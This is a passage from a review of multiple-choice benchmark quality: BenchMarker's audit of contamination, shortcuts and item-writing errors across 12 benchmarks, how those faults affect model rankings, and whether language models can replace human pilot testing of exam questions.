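| Item has a shortcut | 82 | 54 | 0.61 |
| Item breaks a rule (benchmarks) | 81 | 62 | 0.50 |
| Item breaks a rule (university exams) | 87 | 81 | 0.30 |

These kappas are high enough for comparing whole benchmarks but too low for judging individual items. The shortcut judge did best. A second researcher who labelled 50 of the same items agreed with the first on 84 percent of them, only slightly more often than GPT-5 did.

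BenchMarker's web search errs mostly by missing items that are online. When it flagged an item, it was right 86 percent of the time, but the published scores imply that it missed about 55 of the 124 items that people found online. The researchers attribute this to Google's search API, which returns only some of the results a person would see. BenchMarker therefore probably underestimates how many items are online.

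The rule judges tend to err the other way on exam questions, flagging violations that people did not find. People had found a violation in only 7 or 8 percent of those checks, and GPT-5 seems to have flagged about one in ten of the checks where they found none. Each item goes through 19 checks, so even a 5 percent false-alarm rate per check would make about a quarter of perfect items appear to break two or more rules. BenchMarker uses whichever model did best on each rule, which should reduce the problem, but small counts of broken rules still deserve little weight.

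### What the audit found

The researchers ran BenchMarker on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science, general knowledge and common sense, and none of them tests reading comprehension. The SAT items come from the exam's mathematics section.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the items | Online (%) | Shortcut (%) | Breaks two or more rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
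| SAT (mathematics) | Examiners | 24 | 21 | 25 |
| ARC | Examiners | 38 | 6 | 43 |
| AQuA | Examiners | 17 | 20 | 44 |
| MMLU | Examiners | 45 | 9 | 64 |
| SuperGPQA | Experts with a model | 6 | 10 | 77 |
| OpenBookQA | Crowd workers | 4 | 21 | 90 |
| PIQA | Crowd workers | 5 | 20 | 92 |
| SocialIQA | Crowd workers | 0 | 23 | 95 |
| CommonsenseQA | Crowd workers | 6 | 4 | 96 |
| QASC | Crowd workers | 6 | 4 | 97 |
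| TruthfulQA | Researchers | 47 | 6 | 97 |
| HellaSwag | Language model | 0 | 14 | 100 |

Exam questions broke far fewer rules than questions by crowd workers, but more of them were online, often on flashcard and tutoring sites.

HellaSwag's items broke about eight rules each on average, which is too many for false alarms to explain. Some of these violations come from the benchmark's design, because its items are unfinished descriptions and the rules require a question that states a clear problem before the reader reaches the options.

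The shortcut figures are much lower than the options-only scores. Without seeing the question, the models picked the key on 83 percent of TruthfulQA's items, but BenchMarker counts a shortcut in only 6 percent, because the models usually guessed the question too. The check also makes little allowance for luck. If three models guessed blindly and independently on a four-option item, at least two would choose the key 16 percent of the time, and they would probably not guess the question. MMLU's 9 percent shortcut rate is therefore not in itself evidence of clues in its options. ReClor avoided this problem by requiring four correct runs in a row.

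### Effects on scores and rankings

The researchers then tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere on the benchmarks. Averaged over the benchmarks, the models correctly answered 75 percent of the items that broke two or more rules and 84 percent of the others. They did worse on the first group in all 11 benchmarks that had both kinds of item. In HellaSwag, every item broke at least two rules.

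The effect of being online was much less consistent. On MMLU the models got 85 percent of the online items right and 75 percent of the others, which is what memorisation would produce. But on eight of the 12 benchmarks they did slightly worse on the online items.

Removing the online items or those with shortcuts left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. Removing items with two or more writing errors changed it:

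| Model | Rank on all items | Rank without the badly written items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 4 | 3 |

The researchers compared this with removing the same number of items at random, and the change was larger than chance would produce. They conclude that writing errors are the most important fault to fix.

This conclusion is less certain because three of the judges were also among the models tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged seven of the 19 rules, GPT-5 judged four and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged three. A model that finds a question confusing may both answer it wrongly and mark it as unclear, so removing the flagged items could favour the models that flagged them. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first. This could be a coincidence, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell two places, but ruling out bias would require human judges.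 The items that break rules may also be on harder subjects, which would lower scores on them even if the writing did no harm.

### Which findings apply to reading tests

BenchMarker's findings about item writing probably apply to reading tests, because a second right answer or an absurd distractor does the same damage with or without a passage. But reading questions taken from exams are not reliably sound, as RACE's faulty items showed. It may be easier to write a mathematics question with only one right answer than a question about a story with only one best title.

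RACE's questions also came from public websites, so the finding that exam questions are often online applies to them. But BenchMarker searches only for the question and its key, and an audit of a reading test would also need to search for the passage.

Reading tests should not use BenchMarker's definition of a shortcut, because a correct guess from the options counts against an item even if the model also guessed the question.

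### Repairs that add new faults

BenchMarker can also compare a benchmark with its repaired version. For *MMLU-Pro* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo added options to MMLU's questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro then looked for distractors that were actually correct, and human experts reviewed its findings and identified more than 2,200 such cases. The finished questions have 9.5 options on average.

The extra options in MMLU-Pro made it harder than MMLU, and the ten models' average score fell from 79 to 63 percent. But the share of items with an implausible distractor rose from 7 to 17 percent, and the share with more than one right answer rose from 10 to 22 percent. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", but one of the new distractors is "does not change", so a model that picks it is marked wrong for a correct answer.

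The model's distractors may have been about as good as the ones people wrote, and the items may have become worse because each had more distractors that could fail. An MMLU item has three distractors and an MMLU-Pro item has about 8.5. If 7 percent of items with three distractors contain an implausible one, and each distractor is equally likely to fail, then about 18 percent of items with 8.5 distractors should contain one. The same calculation for extra right answers gives about 26 percent. BenchMarker found slightly lower rates than both predictions. Tarrant and colleagues point out that three plausible options are better than four if the fourth is only filler.

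GoldenSwag, the corrected part of HellaSwag, had a similar trade-off. The share of items with several right answers fell from 18 to 4 percent, but the share with grammatical inconsistencies rose from 68 to 79 percent.

The researchers also told three models which rules each TruthfulQA item broke and asked them to rewrite the items. The share of items breaking two or more rules fell from 97 percent to between 64 and 68 percent, but 56 to 68 percent of the rewritten items had an error that the original did not. AdvRACE's makers had the same difficulty when their new distractors made the key easier to recognise. A test maker who repairs one fault has to check for all the others again.

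### Whether models can replace people in a pilot

Trying the questions out on people, as OneStopQA's makers did, would catch many of these faults, but it is slow. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) notes that developers of large exams usually try out new questions by adding them, unscored, to real tests, which can take months and several thousand people. Models could answer the same questions in minutes.

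In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) tested whether language models' answers would be useful. They gave 18 downloadable models 549 questions in reading, history and economics from a national assessment of American schoolchildren, and 504 Cambridge reading questions for learners of English. Each question had four options. They compared the share of people who had chosen each option with the probability a model gave it, averaged over four orderings of the options.

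The larger models put nearly all the probability on one option, whereas people's choices were more spread out. The researchers therefore flattened each model's probabilities to match the human shares as closely as possible. They used the same questions for this adjustment and for the test, so the results are a best case for the models.

The models were most like people on reading questions. On the easiest Cambridge set, the correlation between a model's confidence in the correct answer and the share of people who got the question right ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. The correlation was mostly lower on the other sets, and on some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, the models were more confident about those that children found harder.

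The models did worst at predicting which wrong answers would attract people. Only a few of the largest beat a rule that gives the key the same probability on every question and divides the rest equally among the distractors, and they did so only on the easiest Cambridge set. Using many models would not help much, because they resembled one another far more than they resembled people.

A pilot should also show whether good readers do better on an item than weak ones. Test makers call this *discrimination* and measure it as the correlation between getting the item right and the total score. An item with a wrong key often has low discrimination, because the best readers are marked wrong. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, tried to predict the discrimination of 793 Cambridge reading questions with 42 models,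 including GPT-5.5. When they asked the models directly, the typical correlation with the real values, among questions of the same level, was about 0.01. Having all the models take the test and calculating discrimination from their answers raised the correlation, but only to 0.23. Telling a model to answer like a weak or a strong learner did not reliably make it do so.

Training models on real students' answers may work better. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to reproduce the choices of students at different ability levels. *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (2026) extends this to questions with pictures and reports accurate difficulty estimates for questions the model had not seen. But the method needs many past answers, which exam boards have but usually keep confidential.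 The maker of a new reading benchmark is unlikely to have them, and still needs to test the questions on people to find out which distractors tempt a reader who has misunderstood the passage.
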